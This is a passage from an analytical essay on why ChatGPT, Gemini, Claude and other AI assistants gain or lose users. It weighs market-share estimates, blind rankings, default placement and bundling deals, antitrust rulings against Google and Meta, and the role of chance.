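ChatGPT's website grew from about 19 million visits a month in 2022 to 5.9 billion in September 2025, according to The Decoder. For three and a half years its name was "practically shorthand for generative AI", in the words of Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. That period ended as ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from 76.4 percent to 52.7 percent in the year to late May 2026, according to Similarweb estimates reported by PPC Land (2026).

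Web visits leave out phone apps, where most use takes place. Two firms that also count apps disagree about the size of ChatGPT's lead. Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of assistant users fell below half for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May it was 46.4 percent, with Gemini at 27.7 percent and Claude at 10.3 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Graphite, using Similarweb's data, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of the sessions on six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival reached 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

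The estimates differ mainly because Sensor Tower counts users and Graphite counts sessions. The four months between them explain little of the gap. Sensor Tower counts unique users across an assistant's app and website, so someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop should count once. But someone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude probably counts three times. ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users, Gemini's 662 million and Claude's 245 million all imply the same total of about 2.4 billion, which looks like the sum of every assistant's users, with many people counted more than once.

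Counted this way, ChatGPT's share can fall even if it keeps all its users. Suppose ten people use only ChatGPT, which gives it a 100 percent share. If five of them also start using Gemini, ChatGPT's share drops to ten out of fifteen, or 67 percent.

Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) shows the same effect. In its February 2026 survey of American adults, 44 percent said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 24 percent for Gemini, 17 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent for Meta AI and 6 percent for Claude. ChatGPT had nearly twice as many users as its closest rival, but only 38 percent of the total when the figures for all seven chatbots in the survey are added up.

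Users also differ in how much time they spend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), Sensor Tower's summary of its own data, gives the monthly minutes per user. Multiplying these by the number of users gives a rough estimate of how people divide their time among the three largest assistants.

| Assistant | Users (millions) | Minutes per user per month | Share of the three assistants' users | Share of their total time |
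|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,100 | 215 | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini | 662 | 100 | 33% | 20% |
| Claude | 245 | 120 | 12% | 9% |

Counting time instead of people closes more than half of the gap to Graphite's figure. The definition of a session may account for some of the rest. A website visit lasts until the user has been inactive for 30 minutes, while app sessions have no fixed rule. Opening a phone app three times in half an hour may therefore count as three sessions, but doing the same on the web counts as one. Graphite found that 83 percent of AI use takes place in apps, and Sensor Tower says that Claude's growth came mainly from the web, so this difference probably favours ChatGPT. Graphite also leaves out Copilot and Meta AI.

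Graphite's earlier report put ChatGPT at 89 percent of sessions in late 2025, so its lead has narrowed on this measure too. The size of the fall is uncertain because Graphite has since added DeepSeek to the comparison. Graphite's totals have also changed. The earlier report gave 45 billion monthly sessions across all the chatbots, but the September 2026 figures imply about 55 billion a year earlier.

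The two estimates have different implications for how long ChatGPT's lead will last. Sensor Tower's figures are evidence that its fame no longer keeps people from trying other assistants, while Graphite's indicate that people still usually open ChatGPT when they use one. A rival must still compete for a person's daily questions after that person installs its app. Gemini's user numbers are also partly due to its placement on Android phones, which may bring in many people who seldom use it.

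The share of users who visit no other AI site is weak evidence that ChatGPT benefits from habit, because the largest product will score high on this measure even if nobody is loyal. TechRadar's *Google Gemini just saw a 46% spike in traffic* (2025) reports Similarweb data in which 82.2 percent of ChatGPT's web users visited no other AI site, compared with 49.1 percent of Gemini's and 18 percent of Claude's. But if 100 people use ChatGPT, 20 use Gemini and 10 use both, then 90 percent of ChatGPT's users are exclusive and only 50 percent of Gemini's are, although the same ten people use both.

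Some other measures, such as the traffic each assistant sends to websites, are even less informative. *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (Loupia, 2026) reports that ChatGPT sent 95 of every 100 visitors who reached websites from an AI assistant in August 2026. Gemini sent fewer than three, although Google had announced a billion monthly users. That gap depends heavily on how often each assistant gives people links to click.

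None of these figures can show why people stay with ChatGPT. Its lead can't be due to the weights it launched with, because OpenAI replaced them long ago. OpenAI may have earned the lead again with each new version, or users may simply have stayed. The second explanation is more likely if people kept using ChatGPT even when they preferred a rival's answers. Blind comparisons can help test this.

### Early users who stay

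Among programmers, a single version of a model may have a different kind of early advantage. The OpenRouter study *State of AI*, which covers more than 100 trillion tokens, grouped each version's users by the month they first used it and recorded how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues call the few that did not "foundational cohorts". About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. People who started using the same versions later were much less likely to stay.

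They compare this to Cinderella's slipper, which fits only one foot. Some customers have a task no existing model can do. When a new release can do it, these customers build their software around that version and have little reason to switch. In this view, a model gains such users, called its foundational cohort, only while it is at the frontier, and a model that only matches existing ones gains none. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no foundational cohort.

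If this is right, the advantage comes from both traits and timing. A model needs weights good enough to do the task, and it needs to be released before any other model that can. Its capability is intrinsic, but whether it is the first capable model depends on what rivals have released. If two developers with equally good models had swapped release dates, the loyal users would presumably have gone to the other developer. But the advantage isn't pure luck, because a developer with a weaker model would have gained nothing from releasing it early.

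The higher retention of the earliest users may also have a simpler explanation. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. Someone who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May had four months before a better version appeared, while someone who began in August had one. The May group would therefore have kept more of its members over its first few months even if both groups were equally willing to leave. The earliest users may also have been people with serious projects who were waiting for the release, while later ones were more often just trying it out. Either difference could make the first group look loyal even if the model had not made any task possible for the first time.

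Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues couldn't see what people asked the models, so they couldn't check whether the loyal customers had a task that had only just become solvable. They also picked out the special groups by looking at the retention curves, and the sharpest curves in a large set will always seem to need an explanation. Customers count as retained if they come back at all, even if they have moved most of their work elsewhere.

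A model can succeed without loyal early users. Gemini 2.0 Flash had none, yet Fradkin found that within weeks of its release in February 2025, customers were using it more than any of the cheap, fast models he compared it with. Loyal users also don't protect a version for long, since frontier versions on OpenRouter quickly lose their share of revenue.

### What a well-known name adds

The most direct way to measure a brand's effect is to show people the same answer under different makers' names and see whether their ratings change. Marketing researchers have run similar experiments on ordinary products. Lieberman and Montgomery report that in controlled experiments from 1989 and 1993, people came to favour the pioneer partly because it was the brand they thought of first and because it had shaped their idea of what a good product in its category was like. Both effects could help ChatGPT.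 Someone who learned what a chatbot is from ChatGPT may judge other chatbots by how closely they resemble it.

Blind rankings approach the problem from the other side by removing the name. On the website LMArena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a lead of d points corresponds to

chance of winning a vote = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

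Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the top of this ranking in March 2025, about 40 points ahead of its nearest rivals. Under the ranking's formula, a lead of that size means it would win about 56 percent of its votes against them, so people who couldn't see the models' names slightly preferred Google's. Yet in September 2025, ChatGPT's website had 5.9 billion visits and Gemini's had 1.1 billion, TechRadar reports.

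Even a slight difference in quality could produce a five-to-one difference in use if everyone compared the two assistants carefully and always chose the better one. But in the spring of 2025 people who did this would have chosen Gemini, and ChatGPT remained far ahead. This is fairly good evidence that something other than the quality of the answers kept most people with ChatGPT, and fame and habit are the obvious candidates.

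There are other possible reasons. Many people use a free version of an assistant, which may not run the top-ranked model. Voters on LMArena judge single answers, so they can't reward an app for its voice mode or its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI also released newer models during the summer, so the ranking had changed between March and September. Gemini gained ground later. Fortune (2026) reports that traffic to its website grew 28 percent in December 2025, while ChatGPT's fell by almost 6 percent. If better models caused part of that shift, users took most of a year to respond, compared with weeks on OpenRouter.

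OpenRouter also offers unbranded test releases, which people use in ordinary work without being told who made them. Optimus Alpha, released this way in April 2025, was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fradkin found that it was used substantially in the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, alongside well-known models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Programmers were therefore willing to use a model without a famous name for real work.

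Optimus Alpha was free, however, and being free is enough to attract people to a model. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 attracted users this way in Roo Code, where its maker was named. *State of AI* found that programming made up most of the use of xAI's models until late November 2025, when free access in some consumer apps brought in people with other purposes. To isolate the brand's effect, a developer would have to offer the same weights at the same price with and without its name.

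| | Free | At the normal price |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's name hidden | Optimus Alpha | No clear example |
| Maker's name shown | Grok Code Fast 1 in Roo Code | GPT-4.1 after its official release |

Any two examples in the table differ in more than the name, so comparing them doesn't isolate the name's effect. Optimus Alpha and GPT-4.1 had similar weights but different prices, while Optimus Alpha and Grok Code Fast 1 were both free but had different weights. Hiding the name also doesn't completely remove the brand. An anonymous model attracts curiosity, customers can guess who made it, and its presence on OpenRouter suggests that a serious developer is behind it.

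Unbranded releases also mainly reach programmers, who can see whether a model works on their own code. Someone asking about a rash or a tax form can't easily tell which of two confidently worded answers is right, so they have more reason to rely on a familiar name. Brand probably matters more in the consumer market, where developers have tried fewer unbranded releases.

### DeepSeek in 2025 and Claude in 2026

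Two sudden changes in popularity help separate the effect of a model's weights from the effect of its maker's reputation. In the first, a little-known company released a very good model. In the second, the reputations of two companies changed within days while their models stayed much the same.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known abroad, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. About a week later its free app topped Apple's American download chart. It had no famous name, no placement on phones and no early start, so it lacked most of ChatGPT's extrinsic advantages. Being free helped, because OpenAI reserved its reasoning models for paying customers at the time. News coverage also helped, and much of it was about how cheaply a Chinese company had caught up with American ones. But a mediocre model wouldn't have made the news, so the surge depended on the model's quality, and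 publicity then multiplied its effect.

DeepSeek's later course fits that explanation reasonably well. According to *State of AI*, its V3 and R1 models at first accounted for more than half of all tokens from open-weight models on OpenRouter. By late 2025, after Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax and others had released strong competitors, no single open model had more than about a quarter. Despite its fame from January, DeepSeek had lost share among customers who could easily switch. It did better among the general public. According to Sensor Tower, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini still accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026.

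In a few groups of DeepSeek users on OpenRouter, the share who were active rose again two or three months after they had started, as some who had left came back. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues think these people tried the alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them better. If they're right, this is a clear case of people choosing a model for its traits, and being first played no part. However, a cheaper or more reliable host could also have brought them back, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

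Claude's rise in early 2026 began after Anthropic declined a partnership with the Pentagon and OpenAI made an agreement with it. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to March 5. US removals of the ChatGPT app peaked in the week of March 9 to 15, at roughly 200 percent above their average, and many of the people who removed it appeared to switch to Claude.

Neither Claude nor ChatGPT suddenly became better or worse at answering questions in the first days of March, so the models' weights can't explain this jump. People were reacting to what the companies had done. This is the closest thing in this market to an experiment on reputation alone, and the effect on new downloads was large but short. ChatGPT led again every day from March 6 until at least June, although by a much smaller margin than before.

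Claude's growth over the whole year is harder to explain. Its share of American users rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent between May 2025 and May 2026, and a five-day lead in downloads can account for only part of that. Advertising may have contributed. Huang reports that Anthropic spent about thirteen times as much on advertising in early 2026 as it had a year before. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 0.46 percent of visits to Claude's website came from paid traffic, but that figure leaves out people who see an advertisement and later type in the address.

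Whether the newcomers stayed is better evidence about the model than why they came. Rijo reports that the share of new users still using Claude's website after six months rose from 25 to 45 percent. The article appeared in late September 2026, so people who joined during the March dispute could only just have reached six months. If the higher figure includes them, many who came because of the news found the assistant good enough to keep using. They may also have stayed because of loyalty to the company, saved conversations or habit, and newer versions of Claude had replaced the ones they first tried.

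The episode is relevant to Boudry and Friederich's hope that consumers will reward safer AI, as airline passengers rewarded safer airlines. Many people changed assistants within days over an ethical question, but they were judging the companies' conduct. Such switching favours a disposition in the models themselves only if companies that behave in ways people approve of also train their models to do so.

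## Default placement and bundling

Someone who asks Siri a question, searches in WhatsApp or opens a new Windows laptop may end up using an AI model without having decided to, because the company behind the phone, app or operating system made the decision. A default is the option a user gets without making a choice, and bundling means supplying a model as part of another product that the user has or buys. Both are extrinsic factors, because the company could put a different model in the same place. Such places are valuable. In 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion to the phone makers, carriers and browser companies that distributed its search engine, according to a federal judge's ruling in the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025).

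### How a default raises use

Some people never think about changing a default. Others would prefer something else but don't think switching is worth the effort. Some stay because they have wrong beliefs about the alternatives, usually because they have never tried them. Finally, after a few months people know how to get good results from the product they were given, so it suits them better than an unfamiliar rival would.

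These causes affect S, the degree to which success depends on intrinsic traits, in different ways. If switching takes effort, a rival can still win users by being enough better to justify it. If people aren't paying attention, improving the rival won't win them over. Wrong beliefs have almost the same effect, since a rival's real quality can't influence someone who has never seen it, but a single trial may correct those beliefs.

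### An experiment with Google and Bing

The best evidence for separating these causes comes from web search, where Google is both the usual default and, by most accounts, the better product. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited American users of desktop and laptop computers in the spring of 2024, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met the conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them mainly used Google, and the researchers assigned these Google users at random to four groups:

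- Control: they received instructions about bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search engines.
- Active choice: they had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it. This removed inattention and most of the effort.
- Paid trial: they were offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice.
- Default change: they were offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and then heard nothing more about it.

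| Group | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | No payment | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | 73% | About 40% |

When researchers made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent chose Bing. Inattention and effort alone therefore explain very little of why people stay with Google. Those two factors seem to matter more for Bing, since 14 percent of its users switched to Google when they had to choose.

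Experience had a much larger effect. A third of the Google users who switched to Bing for $10 kept it when they had to choose again two weeks later. When the researchers asked people who had stayed with Bing why, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. The first reason concerns Bing's own traits, but people could have got used to almost any adequate search engine. Many people gave both reasons, and Allcott and colleagues treat both as a rise in how much users value Bing, so their results don't show how much of the change came from Bing's own merits.

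In the default-change group, where nobody prompted people to reconsider, 46 percent of those who had taken the money were still using Bing two months later. The comparable figure for people who had completed the paid trial and then made an active choice was 35 percent. The 11-point difference probably understates the effect of inattention, because a two-day offer also attracts people who like Google too much to give it up for two weeks. In the exit survey, 38 percent of the people in the default-change group who had stayed with Bing said they wanted to, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much trouble.

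People also differed greatly in how much they cared which search engine they used. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent during the two weeks, so placement can easily win over people who are nearly indifferent. But $25, the highest offer, raised it only to 74 percent, and about a quarter of searches stayed with Google.

### Why people need to try an alternative

Allcott and colleagues combine these causes in a model of demand. In simplified form, the share of a default's users who end up with the alternative is

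share = (1 − φ) × F(perceived difference in quality − switching cost)

φ is the proportion of people who never pay attention. F is the proportion of everyone else who would choose the alternative, given how good it seems to them and how much trouble it is to switch. The researchers estimate that φ is 0.34 and that the trouble of switching is negligible. Even if every attentive person preferred the alternative, it could therefore win only 66 percent of the default's users. Inattention alone reduces the effect of quality on market share by about a third.

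Wrong beliefs can reduce it much further. F depends on perceived quality, and in this model people who have never tried a product don't notice when it improves, so Bing could become twice as good without winning any of them. The researchers conclude that Google benefits from being the default mainly because its users never get to know Bing. This problem should be milder for chatbots, since people can hear about a better one from the news or friends, as happened with DeepSeek.

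The researchers used their model to predict Bing's share of American desktop searches under several policies.

| Policy | Bing's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 11% |
| A choice screen when someone installs Chrome | 12% |
| No inattention, switching costs or wrong beliefs | 24% |
| Bing as the first default, with a choice screen some time later | 26% |
| Bing as the permanent default in every browser | 50% |

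Google and Bing account for nearly all these searches, so Google now leads by about 78 percentage points. It would lead by about 52 if people were attentive and well informed. On these figures, roughly a third of its lead comes from inattention and poor information. The rest comes from people's preferences, which may reflect trust in Google's name as well as the quality of its results, because participants always knew which search engine they were using.

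One part of the experiment resembles the swap test, which changes a product's traits but keeps its name and placement. For half of the Google users offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, so the least relevant came first. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 percentage points, and these users rated Bing lower than those who saw the normal order did. Yet Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. Participants had agreed to use Bing for money, which may have made them more tolerant of bad results.

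An AI assistant's success may depend more on its traits than a search engine's does. People usually open a chatbot deliberately, while a search engine answers whatever they type into the browser's address bar, and many already use more than one chatbot. However, the experiment covered only computers. Mehta found that defaults have a stronger effect on phones, where Google has about 95 percent of searches, and most people use AI on phones.

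### GPT-5's automatic routing

Until August 2025, ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default, and anyone who wanted a reasoning model such as o3 had to select it. OpenAI then changed the default to GPT-5, which came with a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the router chooses based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it requires, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

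Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published figures on the effect a few days later, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent. Among Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, it had risen from 7 to 24 percent.

OpenAI replaced the models at the same time as it changed the default, so this is not a clean natural experiment. The new reasoning model had different weights from o3, and Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) describes users' anger at losing older models they had grown attached to. The launch also attracted people who wanted to see what GPT-5 could do. LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announces increasing rate limits for reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced higher reasoning limits for Plus subscribers on the same day as the figures, which was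 probably too late to affect them much.

More fundamentally, the later figures partly measure the router's decisions instead of users' choices. If OpenAI had sent every question to the reasoning model, the figure would have been 100 percent, whatever users wanted. The increase therefore shows that a company can multiply the use of one set of weights by changing a setting, but not that users preferred reasoning models.

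The figures from before the change are better evidence of how people behave when a more capable model isn't the default. Plus subscribers were paying for access to reasoning models and could select one in seconds, but 93 percent of them didn't on a given day. Many had no reason to, since reasoning is slow and does little for simple requests, such as one for a recipe. But if the router correctly identified 24 percent of subscribers as having a question worth reasoning about each day, and that share was the same before the launch, then about 70 percent of the people who could have benefited had been using the standard model.

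The router also lets a model's traits influence whether it is the default. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct, so the few people who compare models can affect which model everyone else gets.

### Bundled assistants and how many people use them

Google, Meta and Microsoft have built their own assistants into their products, which have vast audiences. If placement were enough for success, these assistants would lead the market. The table compares use of these assistants with use of ChatGPT and Claude, which people mostly reach through their own apps and websites. The percentages come from the Pew survey of American adults in February 2026, and the query counts are Google's estimates for March 2025, which Mehta reports.

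| Assistant | Main placement | Adults who ever use it | Queries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Its own app and website | 44% | 1.2 billion |
| Gemini | Android phones and Google's other products | 24% | 140 million |
| Copilot | Windows and Office | 17% | No estimate |
| Meta AI | WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook | 14% | Over 200 million |
| Claude | Its own app and website | 6% | No estimate |

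Placement seems to get people to try an assistant. Copilot and Meta AI each had more than twice as many American users as Claude, although Anthropic's models were among the most capable. But ChatGPT was far ahead of all three bundled assistants. It has also had some help from placement through OpenAI's partnerships with Apple, T-Mobile, Yahoo and others, but nothing comparable to owning Android or Windows.

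Meta AI shows that a prominent position can bring little use. Meta's apps have more than three billion users, but Meta AI received 200 million queries a day, or about one for every fifteen users. ChatGPT had a much smaller audience, but people went to it specifically to ask something.

Gemini's position is harder to interpret because its placement and its quality improved at about the same time. BGR's *Google paid Samsung enormous sums to put Gemini AI on Galaxy S25* reports that Google agreed to pay Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on Samsung's most expensive phones for at least two years from January 2025. Two months later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the blind rankings. Placement on phones is unlikely to explain all of Gemini's growth, because its website also gained visitors quickly and a preinstalled phone app doesn't directly bring people to a website. But placement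 may be one reason Gemini's users spend much less time with it than ChatGPT's users spend with ChatGPT.

Surveys also miss much bundled use. Google puts AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. People who read them haven't chosen the model, in many cases didn't want one, and may not think of this as using Gemini. Mehta notes that the feature has raised the number of Google searches in the United States by 1.5 to 2 percent.

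Apple agreed in January 2026 to build the next generation of its own models on Gemini, and planned to release a more personalised Siri that uses them later that year. This will separate the weights from the name even further, because people who talk to Siri will see Apple's name. If the new Siri is popular, Google's weights will have gained a very large number of users largely because of one decision by Apple, without any help from Gemini's brand.

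### Copilot as a test of placement

Copilot is the best test of whether placement is enough to make an assistant successful. Windows runs on most of the world's personal computers, Office is the standard software in many workplaces, and Microsoft has promoted Copilot in both. Yet OpenAI calculated in December 2024 that ChatGPT had about 85 percent of the American market, Gemini 7 percent and Claude 3 percent, according to Mehta. Copilot and Perplexity shared the remaining 5 percent, roughly. Copilot looks more popular in the Pew survey, but that survey asked whether people ever use an assistant, which favours bundled products that people may open only occasionally.

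Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so better weights can't easily explain ChatGPT's lead over it. The comparison is imperfect, because the two products had different instructions and features and received new versions at different speeds. Still, Copilot was less successful despite its better placement. ChatGPT's fame, earlier start and app design are more plausible explanations for its lead. The case therefore counts against the idea that placement decides everything, without supporting the idea that a model's own traits do.

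This comparison is less fair to Copilot than it looks, because people mostly use AI on phones, where Microsoft has no operating system of its own. A better test would count how often workers open each product when their employers pay for both Copilot and ChatGPT. If they mostly opened ChatGPT, even for work on an Office document, placement would have failed where it should have the most effect. But if both products ran similar models, we could still learn little about the models themselves from that choice.

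### What courts and regulators have ordered

The American case against Google concerned how much of a product's success comes from its merits and how much from its default placement, a question that also applies to AI models. In August 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the exclusive default. About half of all American searches were made in places those contracts covered. But the court also called Google the highest-quality search engine in the industry and credited its engineers, innovation and business decisions.

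In the remedies decision of September 2025, Mehta declined to calculate what portion of Google's success came from the contracts. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because the evidence that illegal conduct had caused Google's dominance wasn't strong enough for so drastic a measure. He also pointed out that the causes are hard to separate. Default placement brought Google more searches, which produced data that Google used to improve its results.

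The experiment raises doubts about how much this data matters. Using Bing's internal records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this analysis speculative, and it leaves out what a company can do with the extra revenue. If they are roughly right, though, Google's better quality owes less to its default position than the court thought.

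The judge extended the remedies to generative AI so that Google couldn't use its dominance in search to gain the same position for Gemini. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the rules, which apply to devices sold in the United States:

- Google can't require phone makers to install Gemini in exchange for a licence to its app store or other apps.
- Google can't make payments or licences conditional on a company's refusal to carry rival AI products.
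- Google can't tie payment for placing Gemini to the placement of its search engine or browser.
- Any agreement to pay for placement must end within a year.

Google can still pay to have Gemini installed and made the default. The judge feared that banning such payments would seriously harm phone makers and small browser companies. Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) says the yearly renegotiations should give rival AI companies a chance to compete for important placements. The judge also rejected mandatory choice screens because nobody had shown that they increase competition. The experiment supports that decision, since it predicts that a choice screen would raise Bing's share by only about one percentage point.

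Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government and the states asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but bar Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it competed on its merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the appeal was still undecided in early December 2026.

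In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp so that other companies could no longer offer their AI assistants there, which left users with Meta AI. It later offered to let rivals back in for a fee. On June 9, 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Meta had five days to comply (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*) and could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it didn't.

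Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a service that European businesses pay for. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline. Italy's competition authority had acted earlier. It opened a case in July 2025 about how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to stop excluding rivals in Italy while it investigated.

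Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, but the Commission rejected this, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta's argument is fairly convincing for ChatGPT, which became much more popular than Meta AI through its own app, but less so for a small, unknown company. The Commission acted because it thought the exclusion could irreparably harm competition before the investigation ended. That is a prediction, and the order doesn't measure how many users a rival gains from being on WhatsApp.

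### Whether placement follows quality

Default placement might not reduce S much if distributors give the best places to the best models. A phone maker that ships a bad assistant annoys its customers, so it has a reason to compare models and choose well. Placement would then be one of the ways good traits lead to success. A distributor may be a better judge than its users, because it has the resources to test models thoroughly.

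Apple's choice of Gemini is the best example of a model's quality helping it win default placement. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on January 12, the companies said Apple had found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models after a careful evaluation. TechBriefly's *Apple chose Google Gemini for Siri* (2026) reports that Apple had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic first and that the agreement isn't exclusive. Google didn't simply buy the position, because Apple pays for the model. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) puts the planned price at about $1 billion a year.

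Companies naturally praise new suppliers in press statements, and Apple probably had other reasons for its choice too. The new models have to run on Apple's own devices and servers, and some developers may not have been willing to allow that at an acceptable price. Apple also had a long relationship with Google, which was paying it around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on its devices. These reasons could easily have been decisive if Apple thought the leading models were nearly equal.

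In the swap test, if Google and Anthropic had exchanged weights before Apple's evaluation, and Apple had been judging mainly by capability, it would presumably have chosen Anthropic. An exchange after the contract would make little difference for years, because Siri's users can't choose the underlying model. Such contests are rare, and a single mistake by Apple affects hundreds of millions of people. Apple was also choosing the developer of the future versions it would receive, not just the version it had tested.

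Samsung's choice of Gemini is weaker evidence that placement follows quality, because in that deal Google paid Samsung. Perplexity and Microsoft also offered Samsung deals, according to testimony that TechYes reports, and Google's offer included fixed monthly payments and a share of subscription revenue. Quality can still matter, since an assistant that people like will earn more, which lets its owner bid more. But a company with large profits from search can outbid a rival whose model is just as good. Money alone doesn't always secure the best position. Perplexity's agreement with Motorola puts its app on new phones, but Mehta notes that the app doesn't appear on the home screen and that users can't call it up by voice.

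The search market offers some support for the idea that distributors would choose on quality even without payment. The judge expected most of them to keep Google as their default even if it paid nothing, because they wouldn't want to alienate their customers. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Apple has to pick what is best for its customers and that Google was still the best choice. Yet Google was paying billions for these positions, which suggests it didn't think its quality guaranteed them. Distributors may have been able to demand the money because they could credibly threaten to choose another search engine or build their own.

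The argument fails for most of the largest placements, because their owners installed their own models without holding a contest. Meta put Meta AI into WhatsApp because it owns both, and would almost certainly have done so even if it had swapped models with Anthropic. The same is true of Gemini in Google's search engine. An owner still needs a model that works, and an owner that falls too far behind may have to buy from another company, as Apple did for Siri and Microsoft did for Copilot. But once an owner's model is good enough to install, a better model from another company has no way to replace it.

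## Chance and popularity that feeds on itself

A model with no famous maker and no deal with a phone company can still win users by luck. A popular tutorial may use it as an example, or a rival's servers may fail in the week the model comes out. Such accidents are extrinsic factors, since they could have helped any other model. How much they matter depends on whether later users choose for themselves or copy earlier ones.

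Suppose two equally good models compete for a million users, and each user picks one by tossing a coin. The typical deviation from an even split is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.0005

or a twentieth of a percentage point, so pure accident of this kind can't create a large gap in a large market. Now suppose the first two users pick different models, and every later user copies an earlier user at random. The first choices then count again through everyone who copies them, and either model's final share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent. In a fifth of such markets, one model ends up with more than 90 percent. If each model starts with 100 users instead of one, the typical deviation is only about 3.5 percentage points, so the accidents that matter most are the very early ones.

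Cumulative advantage occurs when people copy earlier choices and so amplify early accidents. In Arthur's model, people choose the leading technology because its other adopters make it more useful to them. Cumulative advantage can also arise without this benefit, because people may copy when popularity is an easily seen sign of quality or when a website lists the most popular items first.

### Luck among survivors

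In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian warned against assuming that firms survive because they make good decisions. A firm survives if it earns a profit, whatever its reasons for acting as it did, and its success may come from "fortuitous circumstances".

Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. Alchian says about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand. (The chance that a pair lasts n tosses is about √(2 ÷ πn), which gives closer to 80 and 8.) Someone who met only the remaining players might credit the leaders with skill. A long run of success is therefore weak evidence of merit unless one also knows how many competitors started,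 and among open-weight models that number is in the millions.

In another of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on that road keep going, and an observer might call them wise. They picked it by luck, but their choice of road explains why they got further than the others. This differs from Borel's example, in which nothing about the players explains why some of them last.

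Luck lowers S, the degree to which success depends on intrinsic traits, only when it affects a model's success by some means other than the model's traits. If a developer finds by chance a training method that produces an excellent model, and the model spreads because it is excellent, S is high, just as it is for an animal that benefits from a random mutation.

### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured how far success can diverge from quality when people copy each other. They built a website, the Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

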